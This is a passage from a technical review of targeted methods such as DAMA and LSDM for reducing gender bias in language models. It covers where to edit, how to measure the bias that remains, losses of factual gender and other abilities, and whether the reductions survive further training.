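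A likely reason is that LSDM computes its correction at the occupation word. The high-layer edits end one or two layers below the top of each model, so almost no attention layers remain to carry the correction to the pronoun. DAMA avoids this problem by working at the last word, and it reduced bias by editing high layers. Cai's comparison shows that LSDM works best in low layers, but it doesn't show that high layers are bad for every kind of edit.

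The low layers may also suit LSDM for reasons unrelated to gender. LSDM adapts MEMIT's equations, and Hase and colleagues give layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J as the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. LSDM edits layers 3 to 8, which are the same layers if Cai counts from zero and Hase and colleagues count from one.

Two groups edited LLaMA 7B in different places, which allows a rough comparison. DAMA changed layers 21 to 29 and LSDM changed layers 3 to 8. Both edits greatly reduced the bias, so it can be reduced in more than one place in this model. Limisiewicz and colleagues found strong tracing effects in some layers of both ranges, so this result is consistent with tracing.

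LSDM's middle edit in LLaMA 7B covered layers 13 to 18, almost all of them between the two regions that tracing had identified. It reduced the gap by 49% on Professions and 44% on WinoBias, but by only 8% on Winogender. The low edit reduced it by 76%, 68% and 48%. Editing the traced layers worked better, but editing other layers still removed a good part of the gap on two of the three datasets.

Cai's checks of general ability also probably contain a mistake. On all seven tests, GPT-J's scores after the middle edit match the unedited model's to two decimal places. This is implausible for an edit that nearly halved the gap on Professions, so these scores are probably a copy of the originals. The bias results don't have this problem, but the paper reports only one result for each location, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs.

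The DAMA experiments provide useful evidence that tracing can identify layers to leave unedited. Tracing had suggested that the last feed-forward layers of LLaMA 7B slightly counter the stereotype, and when Limisiewicz and colleagues extended their edit to the last two layers, both bias and perplexity got worse. But their edits always started at the same high layer and added the layers above it, so they did not test whether editing low or middle layers would have worked as well.

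When choosing where to edit, limiting harm to the rest of the model can also matter more than targeting the place where tracing finds the strongest effect. For this reason, Xu and colleagues traced bias mainly to low layers but edited high ones.

### A test that could decide

A proper test would keep the editing method the same and change only the location. Researchers would apply the same method to the traced components, to random sets of the same kind and size, and to equally large groups of components in other layers. Some of the random sets should come from the same layers as the traced components, to separate the effect of choosing a layer from the effect of choosing individual heads or neurons. The researchers would also have to adjust the strength of the edit separately for each location, since otherwise the traced components could give better results only because the settings suited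 them best.

One random set is not enough, because the results can vary as widely as they did for Alam's random sets of heads. Suppose researchers test *n* random sets and *r* of them reduce bias at least as much as the traced set does. If the traced set is no different from a random one, the probability of its ranking this high is

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If the neurons and heads found by causal mediation analysis are compared with only one random set, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, even if they do better. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets, and with exactly 19, all of them have to do worse. Researchers should also repeat each edit with several random seeds, because differences between training runs could otherwise be mistaken for differences between locations.

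Tracing the bias, computing the edit and measuring the result should each use different occupations. This matters especially for comparing layers, since edits in high layers may carry over better to new occupations. Cai and colleagues tested only their low edit on the ten occupations they had left out. They could have checked this by testing the middle and high edits on them too. The test should also include words such as "actress", which are gendered by definition, so that removing factual gender doesn't improve an edit's score.

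Since a damaged model can appear less biased, the fairest comparison is between edits that raise perplexity by the same amount. Researchers could apply each edit at several strengths and compare how much bias remains at, for example, a 5% increase in perplexity.

The analysis by Hase and colleagues would also work for bias. For each occupation and layer, researchers could record the tracing effect and how much an edit at that layer reduces the gap between the pronouns. They could then check whether tracing predicts the reduction better than the layer number alone, and so whether it has any value beyond a rule such as "always edit the low layers".

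Existing studies use only parts of this design, such as repeated runs with different seeds. Chintam and colleagues tested only one random set of heads, DAMA's tests include no comparable edit elsewhere in the model, and the main experiment by Gamboa and colleagues has no comparison with random neurons.

Until someone runs the full test, a simple alternative is to try the edit at many depths and keep the depth that works best on a separate set of occupations. LLaMA 7B has only 32 layers, so this is practical for a method that needs as little compute as a projection or a least-squares edit. Tracing could still reduce the number of places to try, especially among individual neurons and heads, which have too many combinations to test exhaustively.

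## How much bias is left, and what else is lost

Judging how complete a fix is takes three numbers: the score before it, the score after it, and the score an unbiased model would get. The share of the bias that remains is

share left = (score after − unbiased score) / (score before − unbiased score)

DAMA removes gender directions from the output of the upper feed-forward layers, and how much bias it appears to leave in LLaMA 7B depends heavily on the test. On the prompts Limisiewicz and colleagues wrote themselves, the stereotype coefficient went from 0.235 to −0.005. An unbiased model would score 0, so about 2% of the effect is left, with the opposite sign. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points, which leaves 78%. On the gender items of StereoSet, the stereotype score fell from 71.9 to 69.3. An unbiased model would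 score 50, so 88% of the excess is left.

The table gives the share left for all four LLaMA models, and for the two methods that Limisiewicz and colleagues compared with DAMA.

| Model and method | Stereotype coefficient | WinoBias gap | StereoSet excess over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, DAMA | 2% | 78% | 88% |
| LLaMA 13B, DAMA | 55% | 87% | 87% |
| LLaMA 30B, DAMA | 40% | 74% | 85% |
| LLaMA 65B, DAMA | 74% | 76% | 88% |
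| LLaMA 7B, LoRA | 61% | 85% | 59% |
| LLaMA 7B, MEMIT | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The coefficient is almost useless for predicting the other two columns. DAMA left between 2% and 74% of the coefficient, depending on the model, but between 85% and 88% of the StereoSet excess for every model. Which method is better also depends on the test, since DAMA beats LoRA on the coefficient and WinoBias but does much worse on StereoSet.

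DAMA may do better on the first test because its edit comes from the same kind of prompt. StereoSet's gender items include sentences about traits, such as whether girls are "soft" or "determined", which don't require the model to choose a pronoun. But fixes don't always work best on the data used to develop them. When Chintam and colleagues retrained the heads that DiffMask+ had found on Professions, about five eighths of the excess remained on CrowS-Pairs and more than nine tenths on Professions itself.

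### How the WinoBias gap narrowed

After the edit, LLaMA 7B's accuracy on WinoBias fell from about 79% to 73% on stereotypical sentences and rose from about 39% to 42% on anti-stereotypical ones, so about 70% of the reduction in the gap comes from new mistakes on stereotypical sentences. These accuracies follow from the gap and the overall accuracy, which was 59.1% before the edit and 57.3% after it. The two halves of WinoBias are the same size, so the accuracy on each is half the gap above or below the overall accuracy.

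In LLaMA 30B, accuracy fell on both halves, from 89% to 77% on one and from 53% to 50% on the other. It also fell on both in LLaMA 13B, but by less.

Limisiewicz and colleagues presume that accuracy fell because the stereotype had been helping the models find the right answer. This makes sense for the stereotypical half, where a model may previously have been right for a bad reason. It doesn't explain the other half, where the stereotype points to the wrong person, so weakening it should have made the sentences easier. A model that guessed every time would have no gap, and part of the narrower gap in the 13B and 30B models probably reflects a weaker ability to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

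### Why the tests disagree

Tests of gender bias disagreed before anyone used them to judge edits. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) drew 20 random groups of ten professions and scored each group on whether its vectors were closer to those of male or female words. They repeated the test with several sentence templates that were supposed to carry no meaning of their own, such as "This is the ___". If the templates were interchangeable, groups that scored high with one should have scored high with the others. Many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation. The results were more stable with the profession's own vector than with the one BERT uses to represent the whole sentence.

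Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five models to predict people's professions from short biographies, and measured how unequally each model treated men and women. One of the older bias measures correlated strongly with this inequality, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated less strongly. They conclude that current measures don't correlate with unfair outcomes in practical tasks, although their one strong correlation is an exception. Five models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that a better CrowS-Pairs score means fairer decisions.

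Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that there is no reason to expect a link between a model's associations and how equally well it works for different groups. A model may associate "nurse" with women and still work equally well for women and men, or it may have no such association and work badly for one group. They illustrate this with a thought experiment and find no correlation between the two kinds of measure across the most widely used models. Almost all the fixes discussed here target associations, so even if one removed them completely, we still wouldn't know whether the model treats people more fairly.

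Some of the disagreement comes from faulty test items. According to Delobelle and colleagues, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and errors in StereoSet, and quality problems in CrowS-Pairs. For example, one item compares "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" with the same sentence using "more determined". English speakers would usually write "softer", so a model's preference between the two sentences partly reflects the awkward grammar of the first.

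If many items have such faults, an unbiased model may not score 50. But even if it scored 60, DAMA would have reduced LLaMA 7B's excess over that score only from 11.9 to 9.3, leaving 78% of it.

Debiasing the training data also gives mixed results. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), models fine-tuned on debiased text did better than one baseline on several tests, but some of these gains shrank or disappeared in wider comparisons.

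### Bias behind a balanced score

A fix can bring a score to its ideal value and leave the bias in a form that the score doesn't measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, demonstrated this for word embeddings of the older kind, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues had defined the bias of a word as its projection on a gender direction, roughly the difference between "he" and "she". They then projected this direction out of every word that isn't gendered by definition, much as DAMA does with a layer's output, so that such a word has no bias by their measure. But the similarity between two such words hardly changes. If *g* is the gender direction, with length one, and *w* and *v* are the original vectors of the two words, the similarity of the new vectors is

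*w*′ · *v*′ = *w* · *v* − (*w* · *g*)(*v* · *g*)

Suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and projections of 0.20 and 0.25 on the female side (these numbers are invented). Removing the projections lowers the similarity by their product, 0.05, to 0.55. Neither word points towards "she" any more, but "nurse" is still close to other jobs that people associate with women.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, then used a clustering algorithm to split their debiased vectors into two groups without any gender information. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, a method that trains new vectors with gender concentrated in one removable coordinate, the figure was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary vectors. Gonen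 and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy in predicting the original bias was 88.9% after the first method and 96.5% after the second, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of this clustering may reflect topic. The most male-biased words include "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-biased include "petite" and "breastfeeding". Words about sport would cluster even if nobody associated sport with men. Gonen and Goldberg would answer that a program can use topic to discriminate just as well. They give the example of a résumé-screening classifier that learns to favour men from stereotypical cues without ever seeing anyone's gender.

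Their classifier is a probe, however, so it doesn't show that any system uses the information.

The WinoBias result for DAMA is stronger evidence in this respect, because it measures a language model's behaviour. On average, the edited LLaMA 7B no longer favours the stereotypical pronoun after an occupation, but some of the association has survived the edit, because the model still relies on the stereotype when identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to.

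Studies of training and of generated text have similar findings. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, cite work by Sun and colleagues showing that alignment, the training meant to make a model behave acceptably, can strengthen implicit bias by making the model less aware of demographic concepts. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), which examines stories about animals, cites a study in which women appeared more often in a model's output but were still described differently from men, a difference that a count of pronouns would have missed.

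### Self-repair

Removing a component may achieve less than expected because later components make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a model recalling facts, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate.

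Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A head's direct effect, DE, is the amount it adds to the logit of the correct next word by itself, leaving out whatever later components do with its output. Then

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

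where Δ is the change when the head's output is replaced by its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Many later-layer heads showed some self-repair across several model families and sizes. The repair was rarely complete, and for a single head it varied enormously from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the model's prediction.

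Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from a step that researchers often ignore. After the last layer, the model divides the vector by a number *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so *S* falls to a smaller value *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

With a logit of 15, a ΔDE of −0.5 and a ratio *S*/*S*′ of 1.02 (again invented), the change is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so shrinking *S* by 2% repairs more than half of the damage. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, setting the output to zero raised this ratio above 1 on every word they looked at. A few feed-forward neurons also contribute to the repair. They normally cancel some of what earlier components have written, so they have less to cancel when an earlier component is removed.

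Nobody seems to have measured self-repair for gender bias. The formula suggests that the rescaling should matter little. Bias depends on the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that", this difference is about 2 in GPT-2, so a rescaling ratio of 1.02 would restore only about 0.04 logits. The cancelling neurons could matter more, since they could affect one pronoun and not the other.

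The evidence from biased predictions so far looks more like amplification than self-repair. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found a head in layer 18 whose output already carries the gender bias, and heads in later layers that strengthen it. Removing the first head might therefore also remove some of the later heads' contributions, which is the opposite of self-repair. D'Souza thought that removing coordinates from attention heads barely changed the StereoSet score because the information had other routes, but self-repair could also explain it. Checking whether later components changed their output after the removal would have distinguished the two explanations.

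Layers can also counteract each other in an unmodified model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the running vector with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. If a layer adds a gender signal and the next one cancels 30% of it, removing the signal at its source lowers the final bias by only 70% of the amount added, because the correction disappears too. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so experience with it may not carry over to the newer models in this respect.

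A measured reduction in bias is still real despite self-repair, because researchers test the whole edited model and the score already includes any repair on those prompts. Indirect effects in mediation analysis include it too. But self-repair causes problems when researchers choose which components to edit, because a head that later components can replace will have a small indirect effect and rank low, however much it contributes in normal use. If the amount of repair varies as much between occupations as it does between words in general, an edit may also work well for "nurse" and badly for "librarian" while the average looks acceptable.

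### Losing factual gender

The edit that brought the stereotype coefficient of LLaMA 7B to zero also removed 88% of the effect of factual gender, and DAMA's other results follow the same pattern. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, investigated whether this is a general problem. They built a large set of prompts that convey gender through a pronoun, a name, a word such as "sister" or a stereotype, and the model has to predict a pronoun, a gender or some other gendered word. "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" both lead to "she", although only "sister" means that the person is female.

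For each kind of prompt, they used gradients to find the smallest circuit that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. Then they ran the circuit for one kind of prompt on another kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is?", fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts that state the gender with a pronoun. Circuits for factual words such as "sister" also reproduced its behaviour well on stereotype prompts.

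This overlap is partly to be expected, because any circuit that answers "female" needs the parts of the model that produce such an answer, whatever the reason for it. When Veloso and Schütze applied circuits for predicting gender to prompts of the same type, the circuits reproduced 77% of the behaviour on average, and they still reproduced 73% on prompts that ask for a pronoun. Much of what the circuits share may therefore be parts that handle gender in general.

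When Veloso and Schütze set the neurons most important for stereotypes to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, the models became much worse at predicting factual gender. They advise against using this as the only debiasing method.

They also found that bias tests can hide the loss. As an invented example, suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 50% and "he" 10% after "nurse", and 60% and 5% after "sister". A fix then changes the probabilities to 20% and 15% after both words. A test with only occupations would count this as a success, because the gap after "nurse" falls from 40 points to 5. It would miss that the gap after "sister", where "she" is correct, falls from 55 points to 5. Most of the tests researchers use for targeted fixes contain no prompts with words like "sister". DiFair contains both neutral and gendered sentences, but Veloso and Schütze could use only 63 of the neutral ones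 and 49 of the gendered ones.

Several researchers have tried to separate stereotypical gender information from factual gender information. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022), Limisiewicz and Mareček used probes to find the stereotypical signal and remove it while keeping the factual one. 2DAMA was designed to do the same but only partly succeeded.

Shan and Mueller are more optimistic. They removed features found by sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons, from Google's Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to label names as male or female, where gender is relevant, and professions, where it isn't. Removing features chosen for their effect on the answers reduced the bias about professions without making the model worse at labeling names. In one case, accuracy on names rose by 0.75% and the bias fell by 6%.

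A 6% reduction is smaller than it sounds. Their measure is the KL divergence between the model's labels and an even split. If the model labels 80% of professions male, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

and lowering it by 6% corresponds to labelling about 79% of them male. As the paper defines it, the measure also compares only the totals. A model that called every nurse female and every engineer male would score zero if the list contained as many stereotypically female jobs as male ones. Shan and Mueller did run a further check on Winogender, which doesn't have this weakness.

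Names may also be the easiest kind of gender information to preserve. In Veloso and Schütze's experiments, the circuits for names were the least useful for other kinds of prompts, so they seem to share less with how the model handles gender elsewhere. A test with words like "actress" or "sister" would be harder to pass. Sparse autoencoder features may still be more selective than neurons, but a test of name recognition is not enough to show it.

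### Losing other abilities

Researchers usually check for general damage with perplexity and a few sets of questions, but perplexity can miss much of the damage. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that debiasing LLaMA 65B raised perplexity by only 3%, while accuracy fell from 44.5% to 40.5% on the harder ARC questions and from 59.6% to 57.2% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. In LLaMA 30B, perplexity improved, but accuracy on the harder ARC questions still fell by 2.2 points.

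Question sets can also miss damage caused by an edit. LLaMA 7B's accuracy barely changed on four of them even though the model had lost most of its use of factual gender, presumably because science questions seldom depend on knowing that a boy is "he". Tests of general ability therefore can't replace a test of the ability that the edit is most likely to damage.

Reducing one kind of bias can also change others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compared how debiasing methods affected the kind of bias they targeted with how they affected other kinds, which sometimes fell and sometimes rose. A study that reports only gender scores would not show these side effects.

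### People who use "they"

A model can score perfectly on most of these tests even if it never uses the right pronoun for someone who is neither "he" nor "she". If a fix made "she" and "he" equally likely after "The nurse said that", their ratio would be an ideal 1, whether "they" had a probability of 10% or zero. WinoBias has only male and female pronouns. Winogender also has sentences with "they", but the scores in the studies of targeted fixes compare "he" with "she". Chintam and colleagues list this binary view of gender as a limitation of their work.

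The omission makes some results hard to interpret. DAMA reduced the combined probability of "he" and "she" after "The nurse laughed because" from 43% to 10%. The coefficients are the same whether most of those 33 percentage points went to "they", which would make the model more inclusive, or to words such as "the", which would mean it had only begun to avoid pronouns.

GKnow handles this better because Veloso and Schütze record the probability of a neutral answer ("they" or "person") alongside the two gendered ones. You et al. went further and looked for neurons specific to neutral language, though their method had the most trouble with this category. Other researchers, cited in *Neutrality Bites*, have fine-tuned models to use newer pronouns such as "xe" correctly.

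After "Alex uses they/them pronouns", a model should continue with "they", just as it should use "she" for an actress. An edit could easily damage this ability. DAMA removes directions that come from whatever distinguishes all three pronouns, so the edited models may be less able to keep using "they" for Alex, and the tests that Limisiewicz and colleagues ran would not have revealed this.

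## Whether the reduction lasts

Nearly all the results so far describe a model immediately after someone changed it. Users may later compress the model, train it for another task, or ask it about occupations the researchers never tested. A reduction in bias can last in three senses: the change stays in the model without anyone reapplying it, the lower bias survives further training, and it carries over to new wordings, tasks and languages.

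### What stays in the model

DAMA and LSDM rewrite weights, Chintam and colleagues retrained attention heads, and pruning deletes heads. These methods change the stored model, so every copy includes the fix. ROBIN subtracts directions from the heads' outputs while the model runs, so anyone who runs the model without this extra code gets the original bias.

The fix that Chandna and colleagues tested takes more work to run. For every prompt, the user's software has to generate a second version of the same length with the occupation replaced, run the model on it, and copy the resulting values into the chosen edges. But the method needs no training, and a user can turn it off for tasks where gender matters.

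*Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024) similarly divides model editing methods into internal ones, which change the model's parameters, and external ones, which mainly rely on a retrieval database. An external fix lasts only as long as the model is used with that database.

Compression can alter even a weight edit. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, so DAMA's edited matrix *PW* becomes *PW* + *R*, where *R* contains the rounding errors. Along a removed direction *b*, the edited matrix was exactly zero, and now

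*b*ᵀ(*PW* + *R*) = *b*ᵀ*R*

Rounding a debiased model's weights to fewer bits probably brings back little of the bias, because there is no obvious reason for the rounding errors to correlate with the gender stereotypes of occupations. Limisiewicz and colleagues ran LLaMA with 16 bits per weight and saw no significant effect on their results, but many people run models with four bits per weight, which makes the rounding much coarser.

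### How further training could undo an edit

None of the main studies of targeted fixes appears to have trained the altered model further and then measured its bias again. These studies cover DAMA, LSDM, the retrained heads in GPT-2 small and the edited neurons in Llama-7B. The follow-up to DAMA showed that the method can work on a fine-tuned model, by editing a translation model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. Because the edit came after the fine-tuning, the result doesn't show that an edited Llama 2 would keep its lower bias while someone trained it to translate.

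The mathematics gives some reason for concern about DAMA. A training step subtracts *η δu*ᵀ from the weight matrix, where *u* is the layer's input, *δ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and *η* is the learning rate. Since *b*ᵀ*P* = 0, the part of the new matrix along a removed direction is

*b*ᵀ(*PW* − *η δu*ᵀ) = −*η* (*b* · *δ*) *u*ᵀ

Nothing holds the gender signal along *b* at zero, so further training will start to restore it if it would improve prediction. It often would in ordinary text, where a model predicts better if it expects "he" after "the boy". DAMA removed most of LLaMA 7B's use of factual gender, so further training would probably restore some of it, and the stereotype could return through the same directions. Researchers could test this prediction with little compute and, if it holds, apply the projection again after training.

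In Llama, ordinary training can't restore a neuron if an edit sets both its input and output weights to zero. The gradient for the output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is now zero, and the gradients for the input weights are proportional to the output weights, which are also zero. But Yu and Ananiadou edited only 50 of Llama-7B's neurons, and training could still change the others to do what those 50 did.

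### Fixing the model before fine-tuning

Studies of other debiasing methods have tested whether the reduction in bias lasts through later training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on one task with a debiasing objective. They then discarded the classifier on top and fine-tuned the language model on a second task without debiasing.

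For gender, the first task was to predict people's professions from short biographies. A second classifier learned to detect gender from RoBERTa's vectors, and RoBERTa learned to make it fail. The second task was coreference. On WinoBias, the final model had a gap of 9.3 points in F1 (which combines precision and recall) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 10.5 when the first stage had no debiasing objective. Some of the debiasing may have lasted, although the variation between runs was about as large as the difference. But a model trained only on coreference had a gap of 8.0, so the extra stage of training increased the bias by more than the debiasing reduced it.

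The results were better for hate-speech classifiers, which often flag harmless sentences just because they mention a group such as Muslims. Jin and colleagues measured how unevenly these false alarms fell on different groups. When both stages used halves of the same dataset, debiasing in the first stage lowered the score from 17.7 to 10.0, while debiasing directly on the final task lowered it to 4.8. The reduction carried over less well when the first stage used a different hate-speech dataset. Debiasing in that stage lowered the score only from 14.0 to 12.2, while direct debiasing lowered it to 4.2.

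Freezing the debiased weights did not reliably reduce bias. Jin and colleagues froze the language model after the first stage and trained only a new classifier. This reduced bias in one of three experiments and increased it in the other two. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

They also looked at why a fix might survive. In the hate-speech experiments, the first stage minimized the task loss plus a penalty on relying on group names. At the end of such training, the two parts balance:

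∇(task loss) = −*α* ∇(penalty)

where *α* is the weight of the penalty. If both sides are large, the task has been pushing against the penalty all along, and it will start to undo the fix once the penalty is gone. If both are small, the model has found a solution that suits both. Jin and colleagues found that their debiased model not only relied less on group names but also had smaller gradients for this reliance, and both stayed small during the second stage. DAMA and LSDM have no comparable stage in which the model learns to do its original task well despite the edit.

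Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with RoBERTa. They removed gender directions from its word embeddings before fine-tuning it to recognize 28 occupations in online biographies. This resembles DAMA's projection, except that a multiplier *γ* controls its strength:

*ĥ* = *h* − *γ* Σⱼ (*h* · *v*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ

Here *h* is a word's vector and the *v*ⱼ are the gender directions. Setting *γ* = 1 removes these directions from *h* completely. The researchers tried values up to 50.

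The edit reduced the model's preference for "she" or "he" with particular occupations, but it hardly changed the fine-tuned classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon's occupation when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Across occupations, the gender gaps at *γ* = 50 had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the unedited model. The gaps also stayed roughly the same size, which the correlation alone doesn't show, since it would still be high if every gap had halved.

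Even a RoBERTa that started with random weights, and so had never seen any other text, developed similar gaps after the same fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.93). The classifier must therefore have learned much of its bias from the biographies, which a fix to the original model can't prevent, even if the fix lasts through fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues also measured the pronoun preference again after fine-tuning. The model's state before fine-tuning made almost no difference once they accounted for how many biographies in each occupation used "she".

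This evidence comes from a gap-filling model used for classification, and the fix changed only word embeddings. The result may be different for an edit to the upper layers of a LLaMA model that is then used to generate text. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) also found that changing gender bias in an LSTM's input embeddings did affect bias in later tasks, so the pessimistic result may not hold for every model.

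### Bias that comes back with a new top layer

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov show how easily debiasing can be reversed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on debiased training data, froze it, and then retrained only the top layers, which make the final decision, on the original biased data.

A simple measure of durability is the share of the reduction that remains:

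share kept = (bias without the fix − bias with it, after retraining) / (bias without the fix − bias with it, before retraining)

The table shows the results of applying it to three of their fixes. For occupations, the score is the correlation between the classifier's advantage for women in an occupation and the percentage of women in it. For coreference, the score is the gap in F1 on WinoBias. An unbiased model would score zero on both.

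| Task | Fix | Before retraining (no fix / fix) | After retraining (no fix / fix) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, by removing examples | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 18% |
| Coreference | Counterfactual data augmentation | 6.63 / 2.30 | 6.07 / 3.67 | 55% |
| Coreference | Counterfactual data augmentation with names removed | 6.63 / 2.42 | 6.07 / 2.86 | 76% |

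Removing examples seemed to work best for occupations, but most of its effect disappeared with the old top layer. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the top layer on the balanced biographies. The correlation was just 0.15, so a single layer can hide bias that remains in the model below it. Counterfactual data augmentation changed the language model more deeply, and at least half of its benefit remained.

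Balancing the occupations a different way, by repeating examples from the smaller group, made things worse after retraining. The correlation was 0.81, slightly higher than with no fix.

A probe could partly predict whether bias will return after more training. Orgad and colleagues measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the language model's vectors, and bias generally returned most where gender was easiest to extract. Probes are unreliable for identifying what information a model currently uses, but whether the reduction lasts also depends on what information the model could use after more training. Running a probe after editing a model could therefore give early warning that bias may return.

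This was still a mild test of whether the reduction lasts, because the language model stayed frozen. Fine-tuning all the weights could restore the bias in more ways.

### Whether the same components still matter

Further training might also move the bias to other components. Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2 on two kinds of text, positive statements about every nationality and Shakespeare, and searched for the important edges again. The top edges changed noticeably in all three models, even after training on Shakespeare, which the researchers say left the bias unchanged. A list of components from the original model may therefore be out of date for a fine-tuned version.

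However, their comparison covers only bias about nationality. A later paper, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), describes what appears to be the same result as if it also applied to gender. The edges for gender depended less on the wording of the prompt than those for nationality, so they may also change less under fine-tuning. Researchers could test this simply by repeating the experiment with the gender prompts.

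### Adding more edits later

LSDM works poorly for occupations outside its list, so its users may want to add new ones later. *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* applies edits to individual pairs of sentences. It counts a model as biased on a pair if the model assigns a higher probability to the more biased sentence, and an edit can lower that sentence's probability or raise the other's. Correcting a general tendency this way could take a great many edits.

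A later edit can disturb an earlier one. LSDM protects ordinary text through the matrix *K*, but a second round with new occupations *E*₂ does not automatically protect the first occupations, *E*₁. If *W*₁ is the matrix after the first round and *V*₂\* holds the new targets, the second round changes the outputs for the first occupations by

Δ₂*E*₁ = (*V*₂\* − *W*₁*E*₂) *E*₂ᵀ (*E*₂*E*₂ᵀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹ *E*₁

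For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, an occupation has a key of 1 and a target of 1, and *KK*ᵀ is 0.1. The first edit lowers the weight to 1.09. If a second occupation also has a key of 1 but a target of 2, the next edit raises the weight to 1.92, which undoes almost all of the first edit. Solving for both at once gives a compromise weight of 1.52.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it can keep the keys for most occupations further apart. All the edits are also meant to make "he" and "she" equally likely, so some may reinforce each other. But "nurse" and "midwife" probably have similar keys, so including the old occupations in every new round would be safer. Cai and colleagues avoided the problem by editing all 299 occupations together.

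### New wordings, tasks and languages

Most of the evidence on targeted fixes concerns this third sense of lasting, and it is mixed. In LLaMA 7B, DAMA generalized well to new occupations in the same sentence templates but much less well to WinoBias, while LSDM reduced bias far less for new occupations than for those on its list. Results in other languages also varied between models and between measures, so developers would have to test a fix in each language they intend to support.

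### A durability test

The experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Orgad and colleagues suggest a simple test for any targeted fix.

1. Keep an unedited copy of the model. Measure the bias of both versions on occupations that played no part in the fix and on WinoBias. Also measure how well both handle words such as "actress" and "boy".
2. Train both versions on the same text, with the same settings and no debiasing objective. Do this separately with unrelated text such as Shakespeare, with a general set of instructions and answers, and with biographies that have the usual imbalance between men and women. Repeat each run with five random seeds.
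3. Measure everything again and calculate the share of the reduction that remains.

The comparison with an unedited copy is necessary because training can change bias by itself. In the coreference experiment by Orgad and colleagues, the gap in the model without a fix fell from 6.63 to 6.07 after retraining. Without the comparison, a researcher might credit the fix with a change that would have happened anyway.

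To pass a reasonable test, the edited model would keep an average of at least 75% of the reduction for each kind of training text, and at least 50% in every run. It should also use factual gender at least 95% as strongly as the unedited copy after the same training. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. The share of the reduction kept is meaningless if the fix did little to begin with. For instance, removing names and gendered words from the biographies lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70, but the share kept is over 100%.

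Of the three fixes in the table, only counterfactual data augmentation with names removed would reach the 75% average. It would barely reach it, and in a much easier test.

Training a third copy first and applying the fix afterwards would also be useful. If this works, as it partly did for the translation model, developers could repeat an edit that takes little compute, such as DAMA, after every round of training, and it would matter less to them whether the effect lasts through further training. It would still matter for models that other people download and fine-tune, since they may not know about the edit or want to repeat it. Any study of a targeted fix could also measure the bias again after four-bit quantization and at the end of a long conversation, since neither test requires training.

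## Compared with balanced data and ordinary fine-tuning

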